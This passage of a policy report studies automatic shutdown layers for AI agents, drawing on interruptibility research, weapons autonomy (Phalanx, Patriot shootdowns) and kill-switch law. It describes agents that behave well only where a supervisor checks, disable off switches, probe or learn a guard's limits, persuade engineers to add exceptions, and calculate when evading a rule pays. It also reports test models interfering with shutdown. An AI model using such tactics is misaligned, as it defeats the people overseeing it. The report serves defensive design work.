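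Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if stops leave no lasting bias in what it learns. It should end up acting as though it will never be stopped again. They treat a stop as a temporary override of the learner's actions, triggered by a person or an automatic rule. Their example of such a rule is one that acts when a robot is about to go over a cliff.

Whether stops bias a learner depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

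r + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation)

where r is the reward just received and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A similar method called Sarsa moves the estimate towards

r + γ × (the Q of the action that actually comes next)

Once the warehouse robot is outside, it can pick up a box for 1 point or be switched off for 0. With γ close to 1, Q-learning gives going outside a value of about 1, because picking up the box remains the best next action even when the person prevents it. Sarsa averages what actually happens, so it gives going outside a value of about 0.5, which is less than the 0.6 for sorting. Orseau and Armstrong correct this with a small change to Sarsa, updating its estimate with an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person forced on it.

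The proofs require the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant stops would prevent. Stops must therefore be uncertain at first and become nearly certain only over time. This training should happen in a simulation, because a real shutdown layer cannot let some stolen passwords through to help an agent learn properly. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is also likely to bias the robot.

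They also leave open whether the same can be done for policy search, which adjusts an agent's behaviour directly to raise its total reward. This gap matters because trial-and-error training for language models is generally closer to policy search than to Q-learning. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that a learner that maximises its total reward has two incentives to get around a guard. It may gain by hiding from the guard or disabling it, and by choosing actions that do not trip it.

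In one of their experiments, a program chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality. In either place it can do the task properly or exploit a flaw in the scoring for an extra point. If it chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what it would do in simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt, and the program loses 3 points. Langlois and Everitt trained each method 100 times and got the same behaviour every time:

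| Learning method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit it, and the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Sarsa, using the actions that actually happened | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Would try to exploit it | 1 |
| Evolution strategies, a form of policy search | Reality | Does the task properly | Exploits the flaw | 3 |

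A program that did the task properly both in reality and in simulation would earn 2 points. Q-learning scores worst, but Langlois and Everitt consider it arguably preferable because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The policy-search program behaves well only in the simulation, where the supervisor checks it. A gate that checks every real action prevents this particular problem because it does not rely on a simulation.

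The drawback of making a learner ignore stops is that it also ignores other things that interfere with its actions. In another test, a program could drink a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. A program trained with Q-learning drank the whisky, although it left its off switch alone in a separate test. One trained with evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch.

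Safe interruptibility also does not improve an agent's aims. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the agent the right rewards. If the rewards are wrong and the agent does not learn from being stopped, it will keep attempting the same harm, and the shutdown layer will have to stop it every time.

### The off-switch game

An agent that is indifferent to being stopped has no reason to resist it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a positive reason to keep its off switch. In the game, a robot wants whatever is good for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

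Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4:

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Dropping the action is worth 0.
- Waiting for a well-informed human is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human allows the action only if it is good.

The robot does best by waiting, since the human knows something it does not. Now replace the human with a fixed rule that blocks 20 percent of good actions and lets through 5 percent of bad ones. Submitting to the rule is worth

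0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.05 × 20 = 4.4

The rule is less useful than the human but still much better than acting blindly, so the robot should submit to it. But if the robot is sure that its action is good, it does better by avoiding the rule, since it then expects 10 instead of 0.8 × 10 = 8. With a well-informed human in place of the rule, it would expect 10 whether it submitted or not.

The values for other levels of confidence are:

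| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Submit to the rule | Ask a well-informed human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −18.5 | −0.55 | 0.5 |
| 60% | −2 | 4.4 | 6 |
| 90% | 7 | 7.1 | 9 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 7.55 | 9.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 8 | 10 |

Avoiding the rule starts to pay at a confidence of about 90.5 percent. In general, the robot does better to submit as long as

(1 − p) × (1 − m) × L > p × b × G

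In this inequality, p is the robot's confidence, m is the share of bad actions the rule misses, L is the loss from a bad action, b is the share of good actions the rule blocks, and G is the gain from a good one. The left side is the harm the rule prevents, and the right side is the good work it blocks. If the rule blocked only 1 percent of good actions, the robot would benefit from avoiding it only if its confidence were above about 99.5 percent. Fewer false stops therefore also give an agent less reason to get around the layer.

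A stop unrelated to an action's value gives the robot no reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a stop to a lightning strike. In the example, a rule that blocked half of all actions at random would make waiting worth −1, so the robot would do better to drop the action. The researchers also say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because the child cannot judge the driving and the car's task is already clear.

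A designer could make the robot less confident, but the more uncertain the robot is, the less useful it becomes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the results to any set of beliefs and any pattern of human mistakes. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) cites a later result that when the human and the robot see different things, giving the human more information can make the robot less willing to wait, because its decision to wait is itself a signal.

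The argument depends on the robot's goal being the human's good. Suppose instead that a harmful action adds 10 to the agent's own score, however much it harms the company. If a rule blocks 95 percent of such actions, the agent's expected gain is 0.5 under the rule and 10 if it avoids the rule. Uncertainty about what the company wants gives this agent no reason to submit.

The 5 percent miss rate may also be too optimistic. An engineer would measure it on the agent's behaviour before the agent had adapted. If training then rewarded the bad actions that got through, those would become more common. In the extreme case where every bad action gets past the rule, its value falls to

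0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −3.2

This is worse than having no rule, because the rule still blocks a fifth of the good actions but no longer stops any bad ones. A company should therefore measure the miss rate again whenever the developer retrains the model.

### Theorems about shutdown

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems that show why this is hard. Under conditions that look harmless, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. A patient agent will also accept a worse outcome now to influence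 the button later.

Suppose an agent expects to lose 20 points if it is shut down ten steps from now. If each step of delay reduces the value of a point by 10 percent, the agent would give up at most about 7 points now to prevent the shutdown. If the reduction is only 1 percent, it would give up to about 18. Long projects need agents that value later points almost as much as immediate ones, so the agents best suited to such projects may also have the most reason to resist shutdown.

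In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) accepts the first theorem but doubts that it shows that agents would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. An agent that cares about people would take an urgent request to stop as evidence that something was wrong, and might then prefer to stop. This argument is good when a person makes the request and gives a reason, but weaker when an automatic layer stops the agent. If 1,000 of the layer's stops are false for every justified one, a stop is very weak evidence of danger, and a well-meaning agent could reasonably conclude that this one was a mistake too.

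One proposed solution is to train agents to have no preference about how long they run. Thorstad describes an experiment by Cullen and colleagues, who rewarded small programs for collecting coins on a grid and for being equally likely to choose a short or a long game. The programs learned to do both nearly perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent would choose the short game half the time even if the long one offered far more coins, which is a serious drawback if the extra time would be valuable.

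Nayebi proves that no single reward can produce every feature of an agent that accepts correction, across a class of situations in which the agent can tamper with its own rewards. Nayebi's alternative is to give the agent five separate goals in strict order of priority:

1. Defer to the human.
2. Keep the off switch usable.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
5. Do the task.

With these weights, success at the task can never make up for failing at a higher goal. If the agent learns the goals imperfectly, the upper limit on its chance of failure in a single step grows in proportion to the error. Developers would still need reliable ways to measure truthfulness and side effects, and Nayebi acknowledges that existing measures must be extended to agents that work for hours.

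Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every agent an attacker might have altered, whether the agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes running. A perfect checker could then tell whether any program finishes, which is impossible. But checking a limited number of steps is feasible, which favours a guard that checks each action as it comes rather than a certificate that an agent will always be safe.

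*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer that the agent itself has an incentive to protect. The proofs cover environments without hostile forces strong enough to break the layer. All these designs depend on how the developer builds or trains the agent, so they would strengthen the outer defences. A company that rents a model usually cannot check whether the designs worked.

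In tests, AI models have sometimes interfered with shutdown mechanisms within their reach. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven recent models failed to comply with 0.8 to 3.6 percent of shutdown requests, depending on the setting, even though they could verify the sender.

### A fixed rule or a changing one

A company could try to prevent adaptation by keeping the rule secret. This might help with numerical limits such as R5, which allows 600 requests a minute, but not for long. An agent that normally sends 100 requests a minute could raise its rate by 10 every minute and would find the limit in under an hour, triggering only one pause. The owner's best chance to notice the probing would be the review after that pause.

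Changing the limit makes it harder to learn. Suppose the layer chooses a new limit between 400 and 600 requests a minute at random each day. An agent that sends 500 would trip it on about half of days and have only a 3 percent chance of lasting five days without a pause. But legitimate work at the same rate would trip it just as often. A fixed limit of 400 would stop both every time, and engineers could at least predict the false stops.

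An open, fixed rule is easier to test and repair. Outsiders can look for mistakes in it, and staff can plan legitimate work around it. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker knows how a cipher works, and keep only the key secret. Every change to a rule can also introduce a fault, as happened when Knight Capital installed new code incorrectly.

Publishing the rules is still riskier for an agent than for most machines. The US nuclear regulator prints reactor trip limits in a public training manual, which does no harm because a reactor cannot learn them, but an agent might learn its own limits. The risk is small for R2, R3 and R7 because, unless the guard has a flaw, an agent that knows these rules can avoid tripping them only by leaving other people's passwords and the guard alone. The risk is larger for R4 and R5 because an agent can stay under their limits by doing harm slowly.

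Replacing the rule with a learned filter might not help. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. Checking a password against a list gives an agent much less to exploit, although the checking program may have bugs.

Developers should probably keep the last layer fixed and open, and put the surprises in the outer defences, such as unannounced audits and monitors that they never use in training. They should also avoid penalising an agent in training for tripping the last layer. A penalty might teach the agent to obey the rule, but it might equally teach it to do the same harm in a way the rule misses. The agent would stop tripping the layer in either case, so the developer could not tell which had happened.

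### If the guard is out of reach

Some people would say this doesn't matter if the agent cannot tamper with the guard. Thornley's example is MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program. It has no representation of the fact that people can shut it down and no way to prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want. A gate on a separate computer is meant to put a more capable agent in the same position.

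The argument is sound for forbidden actions. If the agent really cannot interfere with the gate, its wishes don't affect whether such an action goes through, though they still influence which permitted actions it chooses. An agent that wants to leak private code but cannot reach an unknown computer may publish it on an approved site instead, as in one of the sample tasks that the rules missed.

Nobody can be certain that a guard is out of reach, and an agent's incentives affect how thoroughly it tests the guard. Suppose the gate has a flaw that one attempt in 10,000 would expose. An agent that hits the gate 100 times by accident has about a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw, while one that gains by getting through and makes 10,000 different attempts has a 63 percent chance. The layer should therefore treat repeated refusals as a reason to stop the agent, as R1 does, even though the gate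 blocked every attempt.

The people who run the layer are also harder to isolate from the agent than the gate is. Thornley lists promises and threats among the ways an advanced agent might prevent a shutdown. R3 blocks the maintenance agent from editing its own rules, but the agent can still write to an engineer with a convincing reason to add an exception.

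## Who should arm the layer, and who may hold it back?

People control an automatic last layer through three separate decisions. They set its trigger rule, they arm it, and they may veto or end what it does:

| Decision | Phalanx | The maintenance agent's shutdown layer |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the rule | Engineers write the conditions, and the operator adjusts the speed limits | Security staff write the rules and approve exceptions |
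| Arming | The commander orders automatic mode | The company switches the layer on |
| Vetoing or ending | The operator cancels the shot or stops the gun | An engineer answers a PAUSE within 20 minutes, or resets the layer after CUT OFF |

An agent might persuade an engineer to add an exception to the layer's rule, or an engineer might switch the layer off for an afternoon. Either can let the same harmful action through, so a company has to decide who may change the rule and who may disarm the layer. Armed forces have faced this question with automatic weapons for decades.

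### When the Pentagon lets a weapon fire by itself

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets American policy on such weapons. Three senior officials must normally approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the forces field it. The directive exempts a defensive weapon from this review if an operator supervises it, it targets objects and not people, and it defends a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, or a staffed base, against "time-critical or saturation attacks".

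A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot, and a saturation attack sends more missiles than a crew can deal with one by one. Phalanx defends against both. The directive lists these two kinds of attack without further explanation. The 2023 version also exempts the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels, whereas an earlier Department of Defense version exempted only the defence of staffed bases and crewed platforms.

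Exempt weapons still have to pass ordinary testing. They must finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. If they can't, they must stop or get input from the operator. Their controls must show the system's status and make clear how to switch each function on and off.

The directive does not bind the owner of an AI agent, because it excludes cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon. Its test is still useful for AI agents, and it supports the split in the sample rules between cutting the agent off and pausing it. A stolen password could cause damage within a second, but when spending climbs over several hours, there is time to ask an engineer.

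The directive also requires every weapon to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* says that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats called it deliberately vague in 2016 because the right level depends on the setting. *Defining Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that.

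A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). Being "in the loop" usually means approving each shot, while being "on the loop" means watching and being able to intervene. The operator of a Phalanx in automatic mode is on the loop, which the directive expressly allows.

### Two aircraft in 2003

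The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles from the ground. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew, and then a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains how this happened. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

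Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes correspond to Phalanx's manual and automatic modes. The manufacturer adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely. The Army applied a firing rule from a nearly empty zone to a busy one without allowing enough for the difference.

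Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. No launcher could fire until somebody made it ready.

The F-18 was lost under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference produced a radar track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that a ready launcher would fire at once in automatic mode. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and homed in on the F-18.

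In this report's terms, the officer meant to arm the system but triggered it instead. A shutdown layer could cause the same mistake. Suppose an engineer switches off the maintenance agent's layer for a test and starts eight copies of the agent. Switching the layer back on would trip R6, which allows five copies, and cut off all eight within ten seconds. The control panel should therefore list what the layer would do immediately if someone armed it.

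An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do. The Air Force, which controls Patriot units, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so the order in effect disarmed Patriot against the threat that most needed an automatic response. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles. The restriction was still in place when Hawley wrote, 14 years later.

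### Why people supervise automatic systems badly

After the shootdowns, a general wrote to Hawley's laboratory to ask how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when the job was almost 24 hours of "boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that a crew mostly cannot, because staying alert while nothing happens is hard mental work and people learn to stop checking after a long run without errors. A supervisor who has not been following events also needs time to understand them before stepping in, and gets worse at stepping in without practice.

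The Army made these problems worse after Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 by cutting training and putting less experienced crews on the system. Training was mostly rote drills, which prepared crews for the cases the computer already handled. Official policy required "positive human control", but in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is "de facto fully automated", whatever mode it is in.

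Hawley had described most of these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later said the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. This makes the analysis more persuasive than an explanation made after the fact. But it is still one insider's account of one weapon, and two shootdowns are too few to show how often supervision fails.

Hawley does not oppose automatic fire. Trusting the system too little is also dangerous, because operators who insist on checking every shot in a saturation attack could be overwhelmed. Hawley wants crews to accept that the system can be wrong and to train on difficult and unfamiliar cases until they know when to doubt it.

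The staff who review an agent's stops have more time than a Patriot crew. They have minutes instead of seconds, up to 30 at OpenAI for the most serious alerts. But nearly all the alarms they see may be false, and people who see mostly false alarms learn to dismiss them. A company could mix staged violations into the queue and record how many its reviewers catch. It should also expect little from a last-second veto and assign its best people to deciding what the rule says and whether an agent may restart, because those decisions allow time to think.

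### Harm before anyone can step in

If supervisors react late, the amount of harm an automatic system can do in the meantime becomes important. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, calls this the system's damage potential. It depends on how hazardous the task is and how long a person needs to notice a failure and correct it. For a weapon, it also depends on the rate of fire, the ammunition and the range. Identical systems share the same software flaws, so Scharre adds up the damage that all of them could do together. A simplified version is

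damage potential = harm per hour × hours until correction × number of systems with the fault

Phalanx has fairly low damage potential for a weapon because its range is short and its magazine is small. A fleet of armed drones that chose their own targets over a wide area would have far higher damage potential. Scharre argues that failures are inevitable over a long enough period, so the military need must be very strong to justify a system with high damage potential, but sets no numerical limit. Scharre also argues that a person should approve each attack wherever time allows. The ability to intervene counts only if the person can act in time. Scharre says that a steering wheel gives an inattentive driver in a self-driving car at motorway speed "merely the illusion of control".

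For a shutdown layer, this argument mostly favours letting the layer act alone. A wrong shot does all its damage before anyone can respond, whereas the harm from a wrong stop usually builds up slowly. If a false stop of the maintenance agent costs the company $300 an hour in delayed work, and an engineer restarts the agent after two hours, the company loses $600. Waiting for approval before every cutoff would avoid that loss, but it would also give an agent with a stolen password more time to use it.

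The number of agents can change the result. Suppose the same layer guards 400 agents, and someone mistakenly deletes the release server from their shared list of approved computers. If all the agents need that server and stay paused for two hours, at $300 per agent per hour, the loss is 400 × 2 × $300 = $240,000. The company can reduce this risk by testing each rule change on a few agents first.

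### Where a false stop can kill

Some agents do work that people depend on from minute to minute. Suppose a hospital's agent reads laboratory results and alerts the doctor on duty to urgent ones. It handles 30 results an hour, and one in a hundred is urgent, meaning it needs a response within the hour. If a false stop goes unnoticed for four hours, 120 results build up, and there is a 70 percent chance that at least one is urgent. The agent that sets an island's generators poses the same problem on a larger scale.

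Requiring a doctor's approval before each stop would not clearly be safer, because the doctor may be busy with a patient while the agent marks urgent results as normal. It would be better to shorten the time until correction. When the layer stops the agent, a simple program could send every result straight to the doctor on duty, who would have to read 30 an hour. That is tiring but safe for a night. If the hospital has tested a backup like this, the layer can stop the agent without approval. Without one, the layer should block only the forbidden action and call a person, and somebody on the ward should have the authority to restart the agent.

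An attacker may also cause a false stop on purpose. In a letter to the Pentagon about the update of Directive 3000.09, US Senator Gallego (2026) similarly warned that foreign adversaries could manipulate hastily fielded weapons systems into friendly-fire incidents. Under the sample rules, an outsider could fill a bug report with links to unknown websites, and R1 would pause the maintenance agent if it followed three of them within ten minutes. That pause would only be a nuisance, but an attacker could harm patients by stopping the hospital's agent.

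### What the law asks for

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US Congress, would require large AI developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, from companies that earn at least $500 million a year by offering them to others. A company that only rents a model for its own maintenance agent would not have to build these controls.

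The bill requires a shutdown capability but not an automatic trigger. The Secretary of Homeland Security would order a shutdown after determining that a serious incident had occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Such incidents include interference with a shutdown, unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. This process is far too slow for a last layer, but an order could force a company to keep a dangerous model switched off.

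Ted Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), presents the bill as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, among other events. But the bill's definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply because the agents had left the test by the time they were on another company's computers. Congress would do well to settle this in the bill's text, because developers often run the most capable models in tests before releasing them.

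A company that lacked the required capability could be penalized up to $2 million a day, and one that disobeyed a shutdown order up to $20 million a day. For the smallest company the bill covers, $20 million is about two weeks' revenue from the technology. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, it is about three and a half hours' worth, so a few days of penalties might cost less than a shutdown. The government could also take the company to court.

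A company that thought an order was mistaken would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. The order would stay in force during that time, so a false stop could last a week before any review was complete. The smallest covered company could lose nearly $10 million of revenue in that week, and the bill provides no compensation.

U.S. Congress records list the bill as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July 2026. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

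The government has already used export controls to force one shutdown. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Roll Call reported in *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month.

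Military policy favours limiting the developer's control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, from the same month, tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. A developer could therefore have to keep a switch for its commercial customers but give up sole control of the one for its military customers. The two demands are compatible if the government approves the stopping rules in advance, much as a captain approves automatic fire by arming the gun. If each stop needed fresh approval, the developer could not run an automatic layer on its military customers' systems.

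The EU's AI Act also relies on a person. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. They must also remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which was the Patriot crews' weakness. Awareness alone is unlikely to keep anyone alert through a long shift. The high-risk duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

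### Who pays for false stops

Neither law settles who bears the loss when a stop was unnecessary, yet the answer affects whether the layer is on when it is needed. The crew of USS Stark kept their gun out of automatic mode for fear of a mistaken shot, and the Air Force took away Patriot's authority to fire after two mistaken shots.

Suppose a company's layer makes 12 false stops a year at $5,000 each, and prevents one disaster every ten years that would cost $2 million. The false stops cost $60,000 a year, and the layer prevents an average of $200,000 a year in harm, so it is worth having. But if three-quarters of the harm would fall on customers who could not recover their losses, the layer saves the company only $50,000 a year. The company would then gain $10,000 a year by switching the layer off, while its customers would lose an average of $150,000 a year.

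That calculation could change in two obvious ways. A law or contract could make the company pay for the harm to its customers, so that it would gain $140,000 a year by keeping the layer on. Or the company could reduce its false stops to nine a year, which would cut their cost to $45,000 and make the layer worthwhile even without new liability. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which supports the American bill, argues in the statement from Ted Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". His argument depends on false stops being rare, because few people would drive fast in a car whose brakes came on at random.

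The same conflict can arise inside a company. If the team using the agent pays for every false stop but the company as a whole would pay for a disaster, the team's manager has good reason to ask for exceptions or switch the layer off. The company could pay for false stops from a central budget, but the team would then have less reason to keep the orderly records that R2 depends on. It would probably be fairer to charge the team for false stops caused by its own poor records and the central budget for those caused by a badly chosen limit.

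A firm that sells shutdown layers faces a similar choice. If its contract makes it pay for false stops but not for missed ones, it will tend to set the limits too high. If it pays only for missed stops, it will set them too low, and customers will start switching the product off. The contract should make the firm pay for both kinds of error.

Someone will occasionally need to disarm the layer, for example to repair it. The company can require a second person from outside the team to agree. It can also have the layer switch itself back on after a few hours in case everyone forgets. Before the layer switches back on, someone should check what it would stop.
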